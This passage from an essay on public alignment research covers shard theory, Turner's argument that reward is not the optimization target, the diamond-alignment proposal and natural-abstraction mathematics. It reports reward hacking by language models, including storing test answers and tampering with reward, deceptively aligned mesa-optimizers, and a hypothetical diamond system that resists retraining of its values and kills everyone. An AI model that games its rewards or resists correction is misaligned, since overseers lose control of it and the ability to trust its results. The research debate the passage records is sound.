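Commenters on the forum were much better at getting sentences fixed than at getting the central definition fixed. Mikulik withdrew the phrase "more formally" without argument, and commenters persuaded him that the emphasis on search was a mistake. The sequence still opens with the original definition because Hubinger had reasons to keep it. He gave those reasons in public, where readers can judge them, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But people now use "mesa-optimizer" in both a narrow and a broad sense, and a newcomer who reads only the sequence will learn the narrow one.

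The strongest result is how widely other people used the work. Adam Shimi, who reviewed the sequence in December 2020, counted 62 Alignment Forum posts outside the sequence that linked to it, while Google Scholar listed only eight citations. He concluded that it had mostly influenced researchers who seldom publish papers. Academic citations have since begun to increase, and both the goal misgeneralization and *Sleeper Agents* papers cite the work. Shimi disclosed that he was collaborating with Hubinger, and a count of links doesn't show how many of the writers knew the authors. Some people who used the work do seem to have been strangers to them. EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online chat server, set up a project to find out where mesa-optimization occurs and when it leads to deception. In April 2022, Scott Alexander used the paper as the main source for *Deceptively Aligned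 Mesa-Optimizers*, an Astral Codex Ten post that aimed to explain the idea to a general audience. It started from a joke about the idea that Yudkowsky had shared and most people couldn't understand.

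## Shard theory: a challenge to accepted arguments, made in posts

The researchers who wrote about mesa-optimization worried that training might give an AI system the wrong goal. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) questioned whether a trained system would have a single goal at all. In *Shard Theory*, a sequence of twelve posts that started on the Alignment Forum in July 2022, they argued that humans and AI systems learn many separate values, and that each value mostly affects decisions in situations like those where it formed. They thought several standard arguments about dangerous AI, including some from MIRI, overlooked this.

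### A baby and a pouch of juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explained the theory with the example of a baby who learns to value juice. The baby happens to grab a juice pouch in front of it and drink. The taste sets off a reward signal in the baby's brain, and the brain strengthens whatever computations had just led to the reward. The baby develops a simple reflex to grab and drink juice when it is in front of them.

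Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel, and slowly builds a rough model of the room. One day the model includes some juice behind the baby's back. The baby happens to turn round and sees the pouch, and the reflex leads it to drink the juice. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind. After many such episodes the baby has a cluster of habits connected to its concept of juice, which Pope and Turner call a shard. LessWrong's topic page, *Shard Theory*, defines shards as computations that steer behaviour and become active in particular contexts.

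Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for being near friendly adults. If the two shards simply took turns, the baby might turn towards the juice, then the adult, then the juice again, and reach neither. Dithering earns little reward, so the baby gradually learns to make plans, and its shards influence which plan it picks. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. A simple version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

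| Plan | Juice shard's bid | Company shard's bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the juice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Get the adult to fetch the juice | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the highest total bid wins, the baby gets the adult to fetch the juice. If nothing in the room brings juice to mind, the juice shard bids nothing and the baby crawls to the adult. Turner uses the same idea to explain why people tend to care more about someone they can see. People mostly learned to care about others while with them, so those habits are most active in others' company.

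Pope thinks AI researchers should study this process because nobody fully understands what human values are. On AXRP he compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Likewise, an AI system that acquires values much as people do might pick up aspects of human values that nobody knew how to specify.

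The theory assumes that genes set up the brain's learning machinery but don't write values into it directly. The brain then learns mainly by predicting its sensory input, and rewards steer the result. The researcher Steven Byrnes had already proposed a similar picture in a series of posts. Turner also credited Byrnes with briefly pointing out part of the mistake about reward that the sequence criticized.

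### Where the theory came from

Turner dates the theory to early 2022, when he and Pope became convinced that the usual arguments had serious problems and thought the subject through again. Both had ties to Oregon State University, where Pope was a doctoral student and Turner was just finishing his doctorate. Turner later credited one of the main ideas to many conversations with Pope, who kept challenging his assumptions, and wasn't sure which of them had thought of it. The idea took shape in these conversations before it appeared in a post, but Turner didn't mention whether they had talked in person or online.

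The sequence also lists Charles Foster and Logan Smith as authors, but neither is named on any of the individual posts, so it is hard to tell what they contributed or where they were living. By August 2022 there was also a "Team Shard" within MATS, the mentoring programme. Udell, one of its participants, wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) and thanked all four authors and Byrnes in it for feedback.

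By October, Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, which described the theory to its readers in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. So the theory seems to have begun outside the hub, but one of its two main authors was at a Berkeley institution during much of the public argument.

### The argument over reward

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm gives an AI system a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a capable system trained this way was unlikely to try to seize the reward itself, for example by taking over the button its trainers press. It might do so if it had literally learned to maximise its reward, which is how researchers often describe such systems.

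He called a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A person like this would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. To see why Turner didn't expect training to produce such systems, it helps to look at what reward does in one simple type of algorithm:

change to the network = *α* × *R* × *g*

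Here *g* is the adjustment that would make the action just taken more likely, *R* is the reward and *α* is a fixed step size. A reward of 2 changes the network twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 doesn't change it. *R* determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the action, but the formula doesn't require the network to want *R* or even know about it.

Turner gave the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing facts about rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens rubbish-related habits. Byrnes basically agreed, but thought that much of the essay sounded like a claim about every possible reinforcement learning system, and that such systems were too varied for one claim to cover. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations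 that came before it, and in September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

Turner then argued that reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the system already has them. He asked why a robot early in training would think "this will get me reward" any more than "this will take me to the room with the blue wall". Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would get more reward by choosing whichever actions it expected to be rewarded than by just trying to do the task. Training should therefore favour the first approach over time.

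Wei Dai described how this might happen. Suppose the trainers show the system its reward as a number. A curious system would notice that the number depends on its behaviour, and might wonder whether to try to raise it. Even if it decided not to, a small change towards trying would bring in more reward, so training would make that change. Pope answered that the training algorithm can't look ahead like this, because it reinforces only what the system has tried. Another commenter thought the mathematics would strengthen any existing tendency to seek reward. Turner replied that simpler habits might already be earning the reward, so seeking it would add little.

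Turner also expected that by the time a system understood reward, it would have other goals and would want to protect them. A robot that cares about tidying could work out that pressing its own button would make it care about buttons, and so leave the button alone. People avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Lukas Finnveden objected that this is much less plausible if reward and the intended task often differ slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing the job well pleases human raters 95 times out of 100, while working out what each rater wants to see pleases them 98 times. Training then keeps pushing the system a little towards the second strategy. Byrnes replied that other pressures in training could outweigh such a small difference. Finnveden's objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because companies train language models on human ratings, and human raters make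 mistakes.

Turner's last argument was that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that wants it. He cited evolution and humans as examples. Christiano thought evolution supported Turner much better than the observation that people don't simply pursue reward during their own lives. He called the latter weak evidence because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns rewards.

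The sharpest argument was over whether any of this was new. Turner had written that any reasoning based on systems maximising reward was suspect until someone found other support for it. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper, replied that the paper had already made the basic point. Turner answered that they had still called reward an "objective", and that he was explaining the point every week to people who supposedly understood it. Rohin Shah said the same thing happened to him a lot. Richard Ngo thought Turner was conflating two claims, since a training algorithm can search for systems that get a lot of reward even if the systems it finds have other goals, just as evolution can favour fitness without making animals care about it.

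The essay has 128 comments on LessWrong, including 89 that also appear on the Alignment Forum. Turner changed his mind most visibly. He agreed with Dai that he had exaggerated in implying that nobody should even consider the reward-seeking hypothesis, and edited the essay. He admitted to Ngo that he had misread the well-known paper *Reward is Enough* and hadn't tried hard enough to read other people charitably. After rereading Mikulik's shorter 2019 post, he accepted that at least some people had understood the issue earlier. But he kept his main conclusion, and his best-known critics mostly held to their views. Turner was still not sure that he and Christiano understood each other.

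Readers outside the original debate also changed their minds. In the yearly review, Olli Järviniemi wrote that the mesa-optimization material had been confusing and that Turner's essay had finally made the inner alignment problem clear. Järviniemi then withdrew the review, partly to conform with people who disagreed with Turner, according to a later comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*. When Turner asked why, Järviniemi decided that withdrawing it had probably been a mistake and restored it, adding that reward-seeking behaviour was still very likely.

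Turner had no more success in person with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. After Bengio's talk at an alignment workshop, Turner challenged him over a slide about reward. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio still disagreed. One reader suspected that Bengio was describing what training searches for while Turner was describing the trained system's goals, the same distinction Ngo had drawn online. Turner didn't think that explained the disagreement.

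### Teaching a machine to want diamonds

MIRI had long illustrated how hard it is to choose an AI system's goal by asking how, even with unlimited computing power, someone could build a system that would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is far easier to define than human happiness, so if nobody can solve this problem, aiming a system at human values looks hopeless. In October 2022, Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* described how ordinary training might at least produce a system that made a lot of diamonds.

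The plan starts with a model that has learned about the world from huge amounts of data and has probably picked up the concept of a diamond. Trainers put it in a robot body and reward it for approaching diamonds. They also penalise it for approaching other objects, so that it doesn't just learn to like shiny things. They do this early, while the system is too simple to understand that it is in training and fake the right behaviour.

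The trainers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each of which ends near a diamond. They also offer the system a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, with a negative reward for taking the two and a positive reward for taking the gamble. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the rewards train the system to go for more diamonds.

Eventually the system understands that further training could change what it values. A system that mainly wants diamonds would expect such a change to result in fewer diamonds, so it would try to prevent the change. Its shards, which now include ones for gaining power and winning games, settle into a stable compromise. In Turner's story the system also kills everyone. He accepted this because he only wanted to test whether trainers could choose what a powerful system cares about.

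Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, posted a reply a week later. He objected that a robot that only learns to approach diamonds never learns to think, and that if trainers add tasks that require thinking, they will also reward goals to do with understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner pointed out that the plan already included hard tasks that each ended with a diamond. He agreed that the system would acquire other shards, but didn't see why they had to replace the one for diamonds.

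Soares also expected the diamond shard itself to form around the wrong thing. The system might end up caring about glittering things, stones cut in a certain way, or being near diamonds. Turner considered this one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, but thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it.

Their deepest disagreement was about what happens when the system starts to reflect on its own values. Soares gave the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it, but who may side with the unease after thinking it over. A strong diamond shard might likewise not survive reflection. Turner replied that a shard with that much influence would oppose any change that led to fewer diamonds. He argued that the mocking habit is vulnerable because it conflicts directly with other things the person cares about, like kindness, whereas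 making diamonds and making staples only compete for materials and energy, which the shards can share. He still called the worry legitimate. Another commenter suspected that the shards most involved in planning would win, since they would be doing the reflecting, and that those shards might well be about gaining power.

Soares added that the original problem was to make as much diamond as possible, and that nobody would learn how to aim a mind precisely from a system that makes only some. Turner had not claimed to solve that problem, and thought MIRI had been wrong to choose it. He was arguing that nobody needed the theory Soares was looking for, which would explain how to point a mind at a chosen target.

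The proposal has 67 comments on LessWrong and the reply has 19. Turner and Soares found out that they had been working on different problems, but neither seems to have changed his position. That December, Turner added a note to the proposal stressing that it wasn't meant to produce a diamond maximizer. Soares later complained again about people who answered the diamond problem with training methods that might make an AI system care a little about diamonds in some contexts.

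### Complaints that the theory was old or incomplete

Some readers thought that much of shard theory was correct but not new. One pointed out that Eric Drexler had distinguished between reinforcement learning and reward-seeking agents in a 2019 report. Another noticed that shard theory closely resembled an account of how lampreys, a type of parasitic fish, decide what to do, and saw this as a point in the theory's favour. In that account, separate regions of the lamprey's brain each bid for one action, such as fleeing or mating, and another structure picks the strongest bid. A reviewer wrote that almost none of the true claims were original and that the new ones were usually somewhat confused. The reviewer also thought that Pope and Turner, by inventing new terms, had made it harder for people on the forum to find the existing research and for outsiders to contribute.

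The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised the theory's assumptions about genes. Twin studies show that many human values are partly heritable, which seems to conflict with the theory's claim that genes don't specify values. Turner had answered a similar objection by noting that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, though evolution probably didn't hard-code it. Genes could affect how a brain learns, and how well, without specifying what it learns. Heritability is therefore compatible with the theory, but this doesn't establish how much of human values comes from learning.

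Ngo argued that shard theory was hardly a theory at all, because it mostly restated the common view that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. He wanted to know how a collection of simple habits could turn into an agent that pursues goals rationally. Another user agreed that this explanation was missing. The theory begins with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, so it still has to explain how rules become agents, now within a single mind.

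This matters because, in the standard story, the danger comes from the final agent. If shards eventually merge into one coherent set of goals, shard theory may describe a different way of arriving at the same kind of agent. Turner acknowledged a substantial gap. He replied that he had written about the question once in some detail and was working on a more precise account of how shards might plan.

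### Why the theoretical posts stopped

Turner told Ngo in a reply that he could have written more theory, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had felt "gaslit" by people who said that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had thought of the ideas themselves long ago, but who didn't seem to understand them. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. And theory seemed less important while he had no experimental evidence that real systems form several values that depend on the situation. So he lost interest in posting and turned to experiments.

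Turner would have got a different impression from the site's scores. The essay on reward had 385 points on LessWrong, and Pope and Turner's main statement of the theory had 261. Turner later said he had learned from the yearly review that more people appreciated the posts than he had realised. The scores evidently didn't make up for arguments with people who seemed to have missed the point.

In late 2024 Turner moved his writing to his own website. He announced that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of the community around it didn't meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". Some of his work still appears on LessWrong. Another researcher, answering a critic of LessWrong, was even more negative about public argument in general. This researcher thought the only good way to discuss such things was privately and in person,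 but still considered LessWrong one of the least bad alternatives.

### Mazes and steering

The first experiments used a small network from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner studied it with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, whom he was mentoring through MATS. In March 2023 they published a post inviting predictions, and ten days later they published their results.

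The network's target depended on the situation, for example on how close it came to the cheese along the way. The team found eleven channels inside the network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly redirect the network to a place they chose, without retraining it. This fits shard theory fairly well, since the network seems to have at least two goals that become active in different situations. But it is a small network in a very simple world, and even without shard theory, one might expect it to learn both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", because the two coincided throughout training.

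In May 2023 Turner and others applied the same idea to GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They ran the model on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", and recorded its internal activity at one layer each time. The difference between the two recordings is a list of numbers that roughly represents moving from hate to love. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

new activity = old activity + *c* × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")

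With a suitable value of *c*, the model would continue "I hate you because" with something affectionate. The method was useful because it changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. It is only loosely connected to shard theory, though, and would work just as well if the theory were false. The post has 441 points on LessWrong, more than any of the theoretical posts.

### Where the theory stands now

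Fewer people now write about shard theory under that name. LessWrong's topic page lists 24 posts from 2022, 20 from 2023, six from 2024 and three from 2025, one of which advertises mentoring by Turner and a colleague. The list is incomplete because users add posts by hand, but the decline is clear. Turner had become less attached to predicting which shards would form. He expected the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, and didn't think these would be agents by nature.

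The argument about reward is still active because language models have begun to cheat on tasks. For example, a model asked to write a program may store the answers to the tests its trainers will run. Many people took this "reward hacking" as proof that Turner was wrong. In December 2025 he replied that such a model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which is different from wanting the reward number for its own sake. When Anthropic gave a model opportunities to tamper with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner admitted that this covers only one kind of reward-seeking, and that nobody can yet reliably tell why a model chose an action.

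Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that systems would have no concept of reward early in training, so reward couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it on its own. He would accept that he was wrong if a system trained in the usual way chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, in many different settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. His point that reward isn't by definition a system's goal has held up well, but his prediction about the goals systems will develop has become weaker for the kind that companies now build.

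### How the case does on the four tests

Shard theory is a mixed example of research at a distance. Pope and Turner worked it out in conversation, perhaps often in the same room, so it wasn't formed by strangers in a thread. But they apparently did so in Oregon rather than Berkeley, and Byrnes's posts supplied part of the background. This suggests that two people who talk regularly and have a good archive can challenge the hub's ideas without being there.

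Shard theory produced much better exchange than mesa-optimization did. The twelve posts have 366 comments on the Alignment Forum, an average of about 30, compared with 17 for the mesa-optimization sequence, and interest lasted well beyond the first few posts. Turner had exchanges of several turns with Ngo, Hubinger and van Merwijk, although van Merwijk began one reply by apologising for being very late. One reader wrote out a step-by-step story of how a system could learn not to seek reward, and Turner confirmed that it represented his view. But many of these arguments ended without the participants agreeing on what they disagreed about, and they helped to wear Turner out.

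Objections changed the work. Turner corrected the essay on reward at least three times, and readers can see the dates of two major edits. The most important correction took the longest. He noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, but he didn't publicly give up the argument that depended on it until 2025. The language models themselves probably influenced that decision more than any comment did.

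The clearest success is that others took up the ideas. Well over a hundred posts and comments link to the essay on reward, some as recent as July 2026, although a number of them are Turner's own. The reviewer who found little in shard theory original still thought people needed to know the basics to follow discussions on the forum. Miller's critique came from another discipline, and in 2024 another writer compared the theory with research on human learning in psychology and neuroscience.

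## Natural abstractions: a research programme posted in public

Soares doubted that Turner's plan would give an AI system the same concept of a diamond that people have. John Wentworth, whom AXRP introduced in 2022 as an independent researcher, has been working on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would give a reason to expect such concepts to match. He has developed it since 2019, mostly in forum posts, and several of the results he posted have since turned out to be wrong.

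### Three claims about concepts

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the information about something but still lets you make good predictions. A street map of New York omits the potholes and power lines, yet you can use it to get from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum.

Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that predicting most of what happens at a distance takes far less information than the world contains. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore the position of each hair, because noise swamps any effect a hair might have before that effect reaches the mouse. The second claim is that many different learners, including people and neural networks, end up with the same summaries. The third is that these summaries match human concepts, such as trees and cars.

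The first claim is hard to doubt, since science would hardly work if it were false, but the other two could still be false. For example, one system might track a gear's speed, while another tracks a mixture of its speed and temperature that no person has ever had a use for. Wentworth therefore also claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with few or no concepts in between that a learner could settle on.

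In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 post that introduced his project, Wentworth wrote that the hypothesis would "dramatically simplify" AI alignment if true. In the luckiest case, human values are themselves natural abstractions. A capable system would then already represent them, and developers would only have to find that representation and make the system pursue it. Even if values are too complicated for this, shared everyday concepts would make it much easier to work out what a network's internal activity represents. But a system can represent human values without pursuing them, so developers would still have to work out how to make it pursue them.

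The everyday evidence comes mostly from language. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That would be impossible if they had to choose among every conceivable way of grouping objects, so they must have most of the candidate concepts before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence about machines, because human brains are so similar to one another.

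Several commenters on Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that even people share concepts to the extent he needed. One distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that good summaries exist, from a "unique" one, that there is only one good set of them, and said that only the unique version makes alignment much easier. This commenter noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that an advanced AI might likewise have concepts that we lack. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, which suggested to the commenter that concepts depend on the job and the tools.

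A third reader thought "tree" was more likely to be natural than "justice", which probably depends on instincts that evolved in our species. Wentworth answered that different minds don't need to use all the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow won't have the concept, but two people who do have it won't have slightly different versions. If versions could differ slightly, a listener would need an enormous number of examples to learn which one a speaker meant. This is a reasonable defence of discreteness, but it doesn't show that an AI system would ever form the concept of justice, and alignment needs concepts like justice most.

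### When a summary is natural

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since turned "natural" into a mathematical definition. Statisticians call a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes directly a latent variable, so the pair call their summaries natural latents. Let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ be separate parts of the world and let *L* be the summary. *L* is natural if it meets two conditions:

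- Once you know *L*, the parts tell you nothing more about each other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × … × P(*X*ₙ | *L*).
- You can still recover *L* if you leave out any one of the parts.

The first condition means that *L* includes everything the parts have in common, and the second means that it includes nothing you could learn from only one of them. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

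Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. If you already know the bias, the first half gives you no help in predicting the second, so the bias meets the first condition exactly. Each half also lets you estimate the bias, with a typical error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.02

If the first half has 300 heads, you would estimate the bias at 0.60, and the second half would probably give an answer within a few hundredths of that. The bias therefore nearly meets the second condition as well. Other summaries of the same flips do worse:

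| What *L* records | Does *L* make the halves independent? | Can you recover *L* from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes, trivially |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Almost always |
| The bias | Yes | To within about 0.02 |
| The bias and every flip in the first half | Yes | No, the second half isn't enough |

The second row fails the independence condition because you would still expect more heads in the second half after seeing 450 heads in the first half than after seeing 300.

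Being able to recover *L* with one part left out is a weak requirement when there are many parts. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example that 999 rolls of a biased die are about as informative as 1,000. The 2025 paper uses a stricter version, in which each part alone must be enough to recover *L*. You learn very little about a die from a single roll, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two halves. With only two parts, leaving one out means relying on the other alone, so the two requirements are the same.

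The main theorem is about translation between two minds. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but each has a private concept that explains why the two are related. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's concept could work out the value of hers, whatever concept Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her concept is a natural latent.

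Both halves of the proof are short. Bob's concept makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice can recover her concept from either one, her concept is shared information, so Bob's concept determines it. In the other direction, Bob might use *X*₁ as his concept, because once you know *X*₁, you can learn nothing more about *X*₂ from it. Alice must then be able to recover her concept from *X*₁ alone. Bob might equally use *X*₂, so she must be able to recover it from that too.

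The result still holds approximately when the conditions do. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If every bias is equally likely, the bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and Carol then has about one bit of uncertainty, as much as in a fair coin toss. Her average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). The theorem's bound is twice this average, so someone who knew only the bias would have at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

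The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Bob's concept accounts for everything that connects them. For many systems, no natural latent exists even approximately. The theorem also doesn't show that a neural network will learn natural latents where they do exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue for that only informally. They reason that a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what connects *X*₁ and *X*₂, so a learner with limited capacity will tend to use it.

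### From a writing day to a paper

The research programme began at MIRI's summer programme in August 2019, on the second of its annual writing days. MIRI's newsletter listed two of Wentworth's posts among the highlights. One of them, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, responded to Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* sequence, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can't store a complete model of a world that contains it, so it has to throw information away. Wentworth argued that a good theory of how to do this would make most of the sequence's problems easy.

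He proposed to leave for later the hardest cases, in which a map changes what it describes, as when a traffic app recommends an empty road to everyone and fills it with cars. One commenter thought it might be possible to find the right theory without these cases, but warned that they could change what sort of thing a belief is. The simple cases allow many tempting simplifications that the harder ones would rule out.

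Wentworth continued in *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of at least twelve posts. By 2021 he had a plan for experiments, which required a tool that could find the abstractions in any system. He wanted to use it to check whether trained networks had learned the same ones. The obvious method is to tabulate how every small patch of a chair, for example, relates to every other patch, but this is impractical because the table would grow exponentially with the number of patches. Much of his later theory was an attempt to find a shortcut.

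One of the first results was the telephone theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let *I*ₖ be the amount of information about the first player's message that reaches player *k*. Nobody can restore what an earlier player lost, so

*I*₁ ≥ *I*₂ ≥ *I*₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must level off. Far enough down the line, players pass on practically everything that is left, so in the long run information is either preserved or lost. Wentworth took abstractions to be the information that survives. He later tried defining them without the line of players, as the information that survives when the parts of a system are repeatedly redrawn at random, one at a time, in light of the others. After that he tried the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, which is close to a natural latent.

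The money came from two funders that support a lot of alignment work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, paid for the 2020 sequence and, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the 2025 paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also a LessWrong donor. The paper lists no university or institute for either author, only a LessWrong profile and an email address. Neither the paper nor the posts that mark the main steps of the programme show where Wentworth lived. He attended MIRI's programme, mentored for MATS and met his best-known critics in person, so he was not cut off from other researchers.

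### The 2023 critique

Those critics, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, published their review, *Natural Abstractions*, in March 2023. They divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims, supplied proofs for some of Wentworth's results and argued that he had established less than readers might think. They confirmed their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft. Lang worked on the review through MATS, and the post lists no workplace for Jenner or Chan.

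The three confirmed the telephone theorem and wrote the first full proof of it. They did the same for a second theorem, about the form that probability distributions take when a short summary captures everything relevant in them. Wentworth had hoped to use the second theorem to show that, once you know a system's abstractions, the remaining detail follows a simple standard pattern. He told them that his proof of this connection was wrong and that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false. The first theorem in his post on redundant information also had a faulty proof sketch. The other claims about redundant information and smallest summaries had only rough arguments to support them.

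Even the sound results left out important parts of the hypothesis. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a low-dimensional summary is enough at a distance, but Jenner and colleagues objected that no theorem addressed how many dimensions a summary has. The telephone theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite distance, where most useful abstractions would be lost. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Two systems can also hold the same information in such different forms that no feasible computation could translate between them, as with an encrypted message and the original.

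They also showed that the answer depends on how you describe a system. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If you describe them by their two positions, you can learn the side from either number. If you describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, you can learn it only from the midpoint. Physicists use both descriptions, and Wentworth's theory did not show which was right.

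The three worried that so few experiments had been done. Wentworth considered his hypothesis mainly a claim about the real world, and in 2021 he had repeatedly expected to test it soon, but almost two years after the project began there had been no major test. Other researchers were already comparing the insides of neural networks, with mixed results. Networks often learn similar features, but in one 2023 study networks with the same design and data learned different ones.

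Part of the complaint was about writing for a forum. Wentworth's theory was spread over many posts that each added a small piece, and most of the mathematics was informal, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a proved result. Vague claims are also harder to refute than precise ones, because a critic has to rule out every reading instead of giving a single counterexample. Wentworth had written in one post that he would ignore some subtleties and hope a mathematician would clean them up later, and Jenner and colleagues observed that none had.

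Wentworth replied at length in the comments and accepted much of the criticism. He agreed about finite distances and the form in which systems hold information, and said he had been working on both. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about dimensions basically proven. He didn't accept the objection about descriptions, arguing that there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world because physical influences travel locally. One critic answered that describing many particles by their centre of mass is perfectly reasonable but not local, and the exchange ended there.

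Wentworth also defended his informality. He saw no point in making an argument rigorous before he knew which version was right, and thought academic incentives led people to make their work easy to defend, which slowed their search for the truth. The critic agreed that this happens, but thought more precision would have helped Wentworth find the truth faster. Wentworth conceded that the critic might have better instincts about how hard it would be to extend the results to finite distances.

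Another reviewer was harsher less than two weeks later. They admired Wentworth's ambition and intuitions but had found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" every time they looked closely.

### A prize, a false proof and a machine-checked one

The natural latents work was more precise, and in 2025 Wentworth and Lorell began offering money for help with it. They had two versions of the definition. The looser one allows *L* to contain irrelevant randomness, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss. The stricter one, set out in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, rules this out by requiring each part of the world to determine *L*. It makes the theory much simpler, but they worried that it would exclude too many realistic cases.

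They conjectured that it excludes nothing important. The total error of a summary measures how far it falls short of the conditions, and the conjecture was that

smallest error under the strict definition ≤ *C* × smallest error under the loose one

for some modest number *C* that works for every pair of variables. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They also posted a stronger conjecture, with prize money of $500 plus another $500, and a reader was still asking about progress on it in August 2026.

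Nobody seems to have won the first prize. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the problem and solved it themselves on 22 August 2025. Their proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave *C* = 9.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe a fatal flaw they found in the proof. They had planned to try for the prize, but it had already closed, so they studied the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found the flaw in a step that replaced the original summary with a randomly redrawn one. This step was supposed to increase the error only by a small multiple, but after several days of checking, and with Lorell's help, they found cases where it could increase the error without limit. Their work was a project of Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory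 of agents, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded Harwood's part.

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture. In the simplest case, where *X* and *Y* each have two possible values, the worst ratio their searches found was about 1.82, so they still believed the conjecture. One strategy was to show that the loose error could never be much smaller than the least of three easily calculated quantities. A commenter refuted this bound with two strings of bits in which the first half is identical and the second half is random. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, yet each of the three quantities is large. Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

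On 11 August 2026, less than a year after the false proof, Lorell announced that the conjecture was true with *C* = 1771, after about a month of work with AI models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lorell considered it too ugly to write out in prose. One reader worried that the AI might have proved a different statement from the one intended. Another had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without AI, and confirmed that the new proof also established that version.

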